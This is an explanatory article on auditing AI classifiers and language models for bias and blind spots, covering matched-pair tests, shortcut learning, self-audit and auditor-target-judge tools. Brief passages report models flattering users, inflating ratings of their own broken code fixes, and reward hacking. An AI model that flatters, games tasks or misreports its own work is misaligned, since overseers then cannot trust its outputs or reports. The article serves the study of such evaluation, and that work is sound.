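# Using AI Systems to Detect Their Own Biases and Blind Spots with Targeted Test Inputs

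## What it means for an AI system to audit itself

Auditing an AI system means giving it inputs chosen to expose possible faults and examining its outputs. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, describe the practice as systematic probing with diverse inputs to find failures that developers did not anticipate. The most established form of auditing relies on expert teams who try to break a model before release and ordinary users who report problems in daily use. But a fixed pool of people cannot cover the effectively unlimited range of possible inputs, so developers and researchers hand much of the work to other AI models, which write the test inputs, run the tests and grade the answers. Sometimes the model doing this work is the model under test, a fresh copy of it, or a close relative, which makes the audit a self-audit. Such an auditor may share the faults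 of the model it examines, which Park and colleagues count among the limits of fully automated testing.

### Classifiers, language models and a loan screener

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" or "normal". A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt, which is whatever a user or another program sends it. Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. "Written reasoning" is a plainer and less misleading name, because the steps are an output like any other and may not record how the model reached its answer.

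Developers build both kinds of system by fitting them to a large set of examples, the training data. They keep some labelled examples back to measure accuracy after training. This held-out test set guards against a system that has merely memorised its training examples. But it usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score is mainly evidence of how the system performs on similar examples.

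A language model can serve as a classifier if the prompt asks for a verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loan-screening task that will serve as a running example. The prompt gives the model the role of loan officer and one application with financial and demographic details. The model writes out its reasoning, then approves or rejects the application. The researchers generated 2,500 synthetic applications from a public dataset and tested seven language models on the task.

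In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received what auditors call a matched pair, two versions of the same application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both versions. In the rejection, the ratio was an insurmountable concern, while in the approval, the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

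### Bias and unfairness

A single flipped decision proves little, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. But across the 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than their counterparts. This difference is a bias, meaning a systematic shift in a system's output caused by some attribute of the input.

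This definition of bias is separate from fairness. Suppose an auditor doubles the stated income on every application, changes nothing else, and finds that approvals go up. The loan screener then has an income bias in the same sense that it has a religious bias, and the auditor has found it by the same procedure. Yet a lender should consider income, while most people would hold that religion should not count at all. The test results don't distinguish between the two cases, so someone has to judge separately which factors should affect a lending decision.

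The judgement is easy for income and religion, but harder for some of the other attributes that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, and applications that signalled good English 4.8 points more often. A lender might argue that careful writing is associated with reliable repayment, while a critic might argue that it is associated with schooling and place of birth. Arcuschin and colleagues leave such cases open, and treat each shift they detect as something to examine further, not as a finding of discrimination.

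*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in a slightly different, older and neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In this sense, the effect of income on loans is not a bias relative to good lending practice, which requires it. Danks and London also point out that standards can conflict. If a forbidden attribute carries statistical information, a system must either violate the legal standard by using it or depart from the statistical standard by ignoring it. The practical advantage of the causal definition is that an auditor can measure a shift before anyone has agreed on the standard. The disadvantage is that it labels many harmless effects "biases", a word that most readers hear as an accusation.

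The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, shows why an audit's standard should be fixed in advance. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often the tool produced false positives, marking people as high-risk who did not go on to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to argue that two audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if they use different criteria of fairness.

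### Blind spots, and why an average hides them

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a system goes wrong without the system or its ordinary tests signalling the error. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of an image classifier that is less accurate on tennis rackets when there is no person in the picture. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a blind spot in image classification as a set of images that share a concept a person can understand, and on which the classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest. The shared concept matters because any set of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, but the set helps predict errors on new images only if its members have something in common.

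Suppose the loan screener handles 10,000 applications, and 200 of them, or 2%, come from people with seasonal incomes. It decides all 9,800 ordinary applications correctly and gets every one of the 200 wrong. If g is the group's share of the inputs, the overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − g) × accuracy outside the group + g × accuracy inside it

which here comes to 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. A system that is 98% accurate can therefore be wrong on every member of a group. A second screener, one that errs on 2% of applications of every kind, has the same score, and the average gives no hint of which of the two a lender has bought. A larger test set from the same source does not help either; it only pins down the 98% more precisely. To see the difference one has to score the seasonal workers separately, and for that one has to suspect that they matter.

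Plumb and colleagues deliberately built image classifiers with blind spots by mislabelling the training pictures in chosen groups. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside those groups and close to 0% accurate inside them.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and it was 87% accurate on 22,281 held-out images. When they broke the results down by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera position, accuracy was at least 80% in every group. They then had an algorithm cluster the images without using those attributes, and accuracy in one of the fifteen clusters was only 61%. The classifier marked nearly everything in that cluster as diseased, including about 98% of the healthy hearts, so the 61% is roughly the share of patients there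 who had the condition. This is not a clear-cut example of a blind spot, because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions and the cluster's most distinctive trait was a positive prediction. Another cluster, perhaps more informative, leaned towards men and patients with a high body mass index. Accuracy there was 89%, slightly above the average, yet the classifier caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts (give or take ten points), against 47% overall. Accuracy was still high because most of the hearts in the cluster were healthy and the classifier rarely predicted disease.

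Biases and blind spots overlap, but an auditor needs different information to find each. To show that the loan screener responds to religion, the auditor can change the sentence that mentions it and see whether the decisions change, without knowing which applicants would have repaid. A blind spot is an area where the system makes mistakes, so someone has to supply the correct answers to detect it.

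### Target, auditor and judge

An audit has three roles. The target is the model under audit. The auditor is the model or person that chooses or writes the test inputs. The judge is the model or person that scores the target's answers.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source tool that grew out of work at Anthropic, assigns a model to each of three roles (auditor, target and judge). The user supplies a short description of a situation to test. The auditor uses it to invent a character to play, write the target's background instructions, and hold a conversation of up to thirty turns, rewinding to an earlier point if the target pushes back. The judge then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on traits such as unprompted flattery of the user, and writes a justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude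 Sonnet 4.5.

The loan-screening study divides the work differently. For the auditor's part, one language model reads a few sample applications and proposes attributes that might sway a decision, and a model also rewrites applications to add or remove each attribute. A program can count the target's approvals, so a judge is needed only to determine whether the target's written reasoning gives the attribute as a reason.

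People can hold any of these roles except the target's, or share them with a model. Park and colleagues had 71 people audit a shopping assistant with and without AI help. With help, the share of their attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants frequently accepted the AI's assessment of what counted as a failure with little change, so a model may in practice be the judge even when a person is assigned that role.

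### Degrees of "self"

"The same model" can mean several things, and the differences affect the result.

The closest form of self-audit is a model reviewing its own work in the conversation where it produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate whether the fixes were correct, then compared the ratings with test results. They measured the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.99 when the model saw the fix in a new conversation, presented as coming from the user. It dropped to 0.92 when the model rated the fix one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings of broken fixes.

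The evidence suggests that a text's position in the conversation affects a model's rating of it much more than a statement that the model wrote it. In a related test on insecure code, Khullar and colleagues told models in a new conversation that they had written the code, and the average ratings typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from a user. The paper calls this a "self-correction blind spot", a narrower use of the term. Its average rate across fourteen open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and appending the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. This suggests that the models had the knowledge they needed to see the errors.

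The next degree is a fresh copy, which is the same model in a new conversation with no trace of the earlier one. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to have Grok 4.5 audit Grok 4.5 on coding tasks. A fresh copy is not influenced by the earlier conversation and takes almost no extra effort to set up, but it has the same gaps in what it learned.

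The next degree is a sibling, a different model from the same developer. Arcuschin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check the written reasoning of seven target models, of which only GPT-4.1 was its sibling. The most distant degree is another developer's model, as in the sample run in the instructions for *Inspect Petri*, where two Claude models audit and judge a model from OpenAI. Only the first three degrees count as self-audit, although models from different developers can make the same mistakes too.

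The degree of self-auditing can also differ between roles in a single audit. When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, it wrote the tests, but Slater and colleagues gave the judging to a panel of three models from families that played no other part in the study.

### Other ways of checking a system

The word "audit" often means something broader than a targeted audit. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards. Such a review may not involve any test inputs. A targeted audit also differs from three other common checks.

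A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often meant to represent ordinary use, and its score estimates how well a system does on such tasks. A targeted audit uses inputs chosen because they may cause failures. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) notes that red teaming, the adversarial form of the practice, usually aims to find as many failures as possible within a budget, without estimating how common they are. The failure rate in such an audit is therefore not the failure rate in use. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a search method returns only the other 10%, the user may conclude that the classifier is always wrong about such pictures. Results also depend on the auditor's instructions. For one combination of auditor and target, Slater and colleagues gave the auditor records of the target's past behaviour on a related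 benchmark, and the average score for reward hacking (cheating on a task by an unintended workaround) rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 with no change to the target.

Researchers can also study a model's internals, the numbers and connections that produce its outputs, but outsiders seldom have the access this requires. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, external researchers usually have to treat the model as a black box, auditing it only by its inputs and outputs, while a company's own teams can look inside. A black-box auditor of the loan screener can establish that the sentence about religion changes decisions, but would need access to the internals to trace how it does so.

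Monitoring means watching a system while people use it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes supplying inputs to a black box from passively observing the inputs it receives. A lender who only observes will almost never see two applicants who are alike except in religion, and so will struggle to separate the effect of religion from that of income or neighbourhood. An auditor can easily write such a pair, but the lender sees the applications people actually send, including kinds that no auditor thought to write.

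## Testing a classifier on unfamiliar inputs to see what it learned

A held-out test set usually shares the quirks of the training data, so a classifier can pass it while relying on the wrong feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated shape.

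At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answer on them. Randomizing the shapes' sizes would rule out pixel counting, and randomizing their positions would rule out going by position.

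Position is a shortcut feature in this example, meaning one that goes with the right label in the training data but is not what the label means. The rearranged pictures form an unfamiliar domain, a set of inputs that differs systematically from the training data (researchers usually call such inputs "out-of-distribution"). The meaning of a label depends on the people who use it, and the network could not have learned from the training pictures that "star" referred to shape. Geirhos and colleagues instead define a shortcut feature by its effects: it helps on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that do not. The field still has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which proposes one for two-class problems.

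Shortcut features also turn up in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

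An unfamiliar domain is a useful test only if its inputs have right answers, which rules out testing an animal classifier on white noise. The inputs also have to separate features that went together in training, and an auditor can easily overlook this requirement.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about a shortcut feature is probably untrue. In a version that Neil Fraser published in 1998, the Pentagon wanted a computer to spot tanks hiding behind trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, set aside half of each group, and trained a neural network on the rest. The network identified every photograph correctly, but its answers on a newly commissioned set were random. Eventually someone noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days.

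*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992. They differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank, and whether the clue was the sky, the shadows or the way the film was developed. None can be traced to a first-hand report. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but there is no record that anyone checked. The essay recommends using real examples instead, such as one from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol varied from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the insects.

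The company Aligned AI later recreated the tank story as a real experiment. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days (the reverse of Fraser's weather). They then fine-tuned (further trained) a version of CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, on these pictures. When they sorted 30 of the training pictures by the classifier's confidence that each showed a tank, the tanks and the forests separated perfectly.

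Next they ran the classifier on unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. When they sorted 30 of these by the classifier's certainty, pictures with and without tanks were no longer cleanly separated, and the "tank" end held more pictures without tanks than with them. This suggests a problem but does not identify it.

Leask and colleagues then used an algorithm that looks for other ways to explain the original labels, and found a second classifier that also fitted the training pictures. To see how the two differed, they picked out the unlabelled pictures with the strongest disagreement, where one classifier confidently saw a tank and the other a forest. They say the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that the first classifier relied on brightness and the second on tanks. The second classifier also sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

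A person had to look at the disputed pictures to decide which classifier was right, because both fitted every label. The demonstration is also limited evidence, since it used 30 pictures at a time, gave no accuracy figures, and left the details of the algorithm to a later paper. It does bear on an argument in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that a modern network would be unlikely to classify by brightness, because it starts from a model that already recognises edges and objects. CLIP is such a model, and it still relied on brightness. But the argument concerned an ordinary workflow, in which developers randomly vary the brightness of the training pictures and check what the network responds to, whereas Leask and colleagues set out to produce the failure.

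### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method for finding a second classifier that fits the same training data, and illustrates it with cows and camels. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background, and both would label every training picture correctly. A single correctly labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which one to keep.

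DivDis trains one neural network with several "heads", which are separate outputs that share most of the network's machinery. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled pictures from the unfamiliar domain. Training minimises the sum

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms. L_fit is the usual penalty for getting training labels wrong, so every head has to fit the labels. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. L_reg keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, since a head could otherwise make itself uninformative by calling every unlabelled picture a cow.

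Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows and camels, each as often on grass as on sand. Knowing the answer of a head that classifies by animal then doesn't help predict the answer of a head that classifies by background, so their mutual information is 0. Two heads that classify by animal always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. A head that always gave the opposite answer to one of these would also score 1 bit, because one could work out either answer from the other. Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement because the reversed head still relies on the same feature.

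DivDis works best when the unlabelled data separate the features thoroughly. In the example, if only one unlabelled picture in ten showed an animal on the "wrong" background, the animal head and the background head would have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. The objective would then penalise the pair of classifiers that the auditor is looking for.

To choose between the heads, Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the few pictures on which the heads differ most, normally 16. They tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with training data in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% as an ensemble, and 36.0% when the researchers used the same labels to choose the better one. Independent training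 evidently gives both classifiers the same shortcut, so choosing between them helps little. On a less artificial task, detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images.

Lee and colleagues built DivDis to produce better classifiers, but an auditor can also use it to choose test inputs. The pictures on which the heads disagree separate the candidate rules, so the auditor can run the target on them and see which head's predictions match the target's.

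### Letting a language model propose the features

DivDis finds candidate features in data, but an auditor may not have that data. Two systems from 2025 instead use a language model to suggest features. Auditors also apply this idea to decisions about text, such as loan applications.

Classifier-to-Bias needs only the image classifier and a text description of its task. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the description to list, for each category, attributes that might affect accuracy and their possible values. For the category "minibus" it might list lighting, with the values day and night. The language model then writes a caption for each combination of category and value, and a search tool finds 20 matching pictures per caption, on the web or in a large collection of captioned images. The caption also provides the correct answer, so nobody has to label the pictures.

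The system scores each value as the classifier's accuracy on pictures with that value minus its average accuracy on the attribute's other values. If a classifier recognised 90% of minibuses by day and 70% by night, day would score +0.2 and night −0.2. A score of at least 0.05 in either direction counts as a detected bias. One widely used classifier did recognise minibuses better by day than by night, and another recognised rectangular birdhouses better than spherical ones.

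These scores compare accuracy across different pictures, so they are better suited to finding blind spots than to measuring bias in the causal sense. Minibuses photographed at night, for example, may also be further away or more blurred.

The developers checked the results against datasets in which people had annotated attributes. On a collection of celebrity faces, Classifier-to-Bias detected up to 12.3% of the biases found in the annotations, compared with 4.5% for an earlier method that, unlike it, used labelled data. It reported another 6.9% in the wrong direction and missed the rest. On everyday objects, it detected between 7.5% and 11.2% in the right direction and between 7.2% and 12.0% in the wrong one, so when it flagged a real bias, it was about as likely to get the direction wrong as right. Some of the misses reflect a strict rule for matching differently worded attributes, but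 that rule cannot explain the wrong directions. The search step is a more likely cause, since fewer than half of the pictures it found showed both the intended object and attribute. The system is inexpensive and needs no data, but its output is best treated as a list of suspected biases.

The second system can run follow-up experiments. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tools for experimenting on a vision model. The agent can look up the real photographs that the vision model scores highest for a category, generate new pictures, edit existing ones, and read the resulting scores. It proposes an attribute the vision model may rely on, designs experiments to test it, and continues until it reaches a conclusion, such as that the vision model detects teddy bears more strongly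 in educational settings.

A second stage tests the conclusion. A separate language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten of pictures that should score low, and an image generator produces the pictures. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent examines the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy bear case, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its conclusion. The agent can run up to ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, but it usually stops after two to four.

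To find out how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 targets with planted faults, which researchers add deliberately to see whether an auditor finds them. Each target combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if some attribute was missing. For example, a bird detector might respond fully only to birds on beaches. The agent's descriptions predicted the targets' scores better with each round. GPT-4 compared them with descriptions from three simpler methods and, where the planted fault was strong, judged the agent's closer to the truth about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference.

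The agent had more trouble with combinations of attributes. When a target required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped looking after the first success. It also did worse on planted faults that ran against stereotype, such as an apron detector that favoured men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's own expectations limit which hypotheses it considers. Such an auditor can therefore have blind spots of its own, even though it is a very different model from its target.

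The agent also examined models in use. It reported that CLIP relies partly on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. If the last finding is right, the detector is least reliable for people who step into the road away from a crosswalk, where drivers do not expect them.

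### High accuracy on a distant topic

An unfamiliar domain can be very different from the training data and still fail to distinguish between the features a classifier might have learned. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found this in reward models, which are models that judge responses for developers to use in training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a language model, to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. After fine-tuning only on Python programming problems, it chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy alone did not show that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

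The researchers then wrote examples in which the response that followed the instruction sounded less like an ordinary helpful answer than the one that didn't. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn the responder $100. Reward models often preferred the response in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. History questions had not revealed this because, for history as for Python, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the one that sounds right.

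Clymer and colleagues looked for the feature that the models were following instead. One candidate was low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. Averaged over 69 pairs of training and test domains, the fine-tuned model picked the correct response 66% of the time and the more predictable response 70% of the time. But if predictability were the shortcut, models should rely on it more after training on data where it worked well, and Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind (a correlation of 0.2). They suggest that the models may instead have learned features that are common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, but they describe their evidence for this as weak, so the study does not establish which feature the models learned.

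### From a test result to what the classifier learned

All of these tests invite the same inference. For the tank detector it runs as follows:

1. In the training pictures, tanks and brightness went together. In the new pictures they come apart.
2. On the new pictures, the classifier's answers follow brightness and not tanks.
3. Therefore the classifier learned to detect brightness, not tanks.

We can infer what the classifier learned in training from its behaviour on the new pictures only if we make further assumptions, and each of them could be wrong.

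One assumption is that nothing else varies with brightness in the new pictures. Bright days also bring sharp shadows and blue skies, and a classifier that relied on shadows might give the same answers as one that relied on brightness. A dispute about image classifiers shows how a third feature can go unnoticed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier, tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to use shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed textures also carried colours and fragments of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object.

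Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary pictures. ResNet50, a common convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape, an option missing from tests that make a network choose between texture and shape.

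An auditor can test whether the classifier relies on light or on a related feature such as shadow by showing it more pictures, for instance of bright scenes without shadows, but can never be sure of having thought of every feature. The auditor can more safely conclude that a classifier that consistently rejects tanks in the dark has not learned to detect tanks in general, whether it relies on light, shadow or sky.

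That still assumes that the errors come from following a feature and not from confusion. Almost any classifier does worse on sufficiently strange inputs. The random results in the legend would not have settled the matter, as the accuracy of three idealised tank detectors shows:

| New pictures | Detects tanks | Follows brightness | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, bright | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Forest, dark | 100% | 100% | 50% |
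| Tank, dark | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Forest, bright | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All four in equal numbers | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier that follows brightness and the one that guesses get the same overall score. They differ only in the separate rows, because a classifier that follows a feature makes errors in a predictable direction. The bright tanks and dark forests are as new to the classifier as the other pictures, so they also control for unfamiliarity.

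When a test removes features instead of setting them against each other, there is no such pattern to look for. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise this problem against Burgert and colleagues. A large loss of accuracy may mean that the network relied heavily on the missing feature, or only that the alteration did a great deal of damage. To compare like with like, they estimate the damage as

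damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They calculate it from simple hand-designed image features, not from the network under test. A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as before. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from distorting the shapes.

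This result again suggests that texture matters more, but it is not decisive either. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled grid with a smooth distortion, which is gentler and may account for part of the reversal. Also, two alterations that do equal damage by a hand-designed measure may not be equally unfamiliar to a neural network.

The last assumption is that the classifier uses the same rule at home, on inputs like those in its training data. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between the feature that wins when two conflict and the features on which ordinary recognition depends. Suppose a tank detector computes the score

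s = 2b + t

where b is +1 for a bright picture and −1 for a dark one, t is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if not, and a positive score means "tank". On every picture where the two conflict, brightness wins, so the test would suggest that the detector had learned nothing about tanks. But on a picture of medium brightness, where b is 0, it detects tanks perfectly. It learned both features and gave one of them more weight. An auditor can look for this by making brightness neutral in ordinary pictures and checking whether the classifier still works.

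How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone who plans to use the detector on dark days needs to know that it will miss tanks then, and the first two premises are enough to show this if the test pictures resemble the ones it will be used on. But someone who wants to repair the detector needs to know that it already responds to tanks, because retraining may then only need to change the weights.

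### Two classifiers that agree on every test image

Suppose one tank detector looks for the outline of a tank, and another looks for the ruts that a tank leaves in soft ground. An auditor who knows the legend tests both on 1,000 new pictures of tanks and empty forests in every kind of weather. All the tanks drove to their positions through mud and no other vehicles did, so ruts appear in every picture with a tank and in no others. Both detectors classify all 1,000 pictures correctly. The auditor correctly reports that neither relies on brightness, but also reports that both have learned to recognise tanks, when the second has only learned to recognise ruts.

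Further analysis of the 1,000 answers cannot correct the mistake, because the two sets of answers are identical. Lee and colleagues formalise this limit by treating two classifiers f and g as equivalent on a set of unlabelled inputs D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Testing on D can show which group of equivalent classifiers the target belongs to, but not which member of the group it is. Adding a picture to D helps only if some members of the group classify it differently. For example, a picture of a field that tanks have just left would distinguish the two detectors, but another thousand pictures of tanks in mud would not.

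The two detectors would be equally good in practice only if they agreed on every picture that either would ever receive. The auditor has tested only a sample, and the rut detector will miss tanks on bare rock, where they leave no ruts. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar case in animals. Rats in a maze appeared to distinguish subtle differences in colour, which surprised the researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to see the colours disappeared when the researchers controlled for smell.

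## Matched pairs that differ in one detail

An auditor can easily isolate a single feature in a text, for example by changing one sentence in a loan application and keeping every other character the same. The two versions form a matched pair. If the AI system being tested approves one and rejects the other, the pair is discordant.

Economists tried the method on people first. In a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names drew more call-backs than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but an auditor can give a language model both versions of every pair in separate conversations, where it cannot compare them.

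### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor gives the loan screener 1,000 matched pairs. Version A mentions a minority religion and version B the majority one, and the decisions come out as follows:

| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 500 | 60 |
| A rejected | 30 | 410 |

The screener approves 560 applications in version A and 530 in version B. The effect size is the difference between the two approval rates, here 56% − 53% = 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with the same decision on both versions add equally to both rates, so the auditor can also calculate the effect from the 90 discordant pairs alone, as (60 − 30) / 1,000.

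A gap of 3 points could still be luck. If religion made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the 90 flips would split roughly 45 to 45. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 90 = 10

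If religion had no effect, a value of 10 or more would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002). With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, this approximation is poor, and the auditor should calculate the exact coin-toss probability. Five discordant pairs can never meet the usual threshold of 0.05, because five coin tosses all land on the same side 6.25% of the time.

Pairing makes the test much more powerful. If the auditor had used version A for 1,000 applicants and version B for 1,000 different ones, and seen the same rates of 56% and 53%, the standard test for two separate groups would give p ≈ 0.18. Applicants differ in income and debt far more than the two versions differ, and this variation would obscure a 3-point effect. Matched pairs remove it by comparing each applicant only with themselves.

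### Flips that have no direction

Language models can also change their answer when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patients without changing the input. When they compared the runs two at a time, a decision such as whether to admit the patient differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who changes the patient's race and sees 9% of decisions flip therefore has little evidence that race made the difference.

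The flip rate is also a surprisingly blunt measure of a real effect. For a single application, let δ be the difference between the chances of approval under the two versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average rate of disagreement between reruns of the same version + δ²

The screener might approve a borderline application 50% of the time in one version and 60% in the other. Two runs of the first version would disagree half the time, but so would one run of each version (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5), so the flip rate would not reveal the ten-point effect. The direction of the flips would reveal it, since among 1,000 such applications about 300 would flip towards approval and 200 away from it, giving a McNemar statistic of 20. The auditor needs only one run of each version for this test, because random flips go both ways equally often.

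*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows that the rate of flipped decisions can differ widely from the rate of harm. On a standard dataset called Adult, changing protected attributes flipped 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.90% of decisions had gone against a person because of those attributes. On the COMPAS data, 2.7% flipped and 2.65% had gone against a person for this reason, so the rate of harm was about three times as high as on Adult, with a third as many flips.

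Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose the sentence about religion reliably wins approval for 100 applicants and reliably loses it for 100 others. The effect size and McNemar's statistic are both zero, although religion settled the outcome for 200 people. Random flipping could produce the same totals. To tell a consistent effect from random flipping, the auditor has to run both versions of each application many times and check whether the same applicants flip in the same direction. If they do, the next step is to look for what separates the two groups. Perhaps the sentence helps people who want small loans and hurts people who want large ones.

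### A test set that a language model wrote

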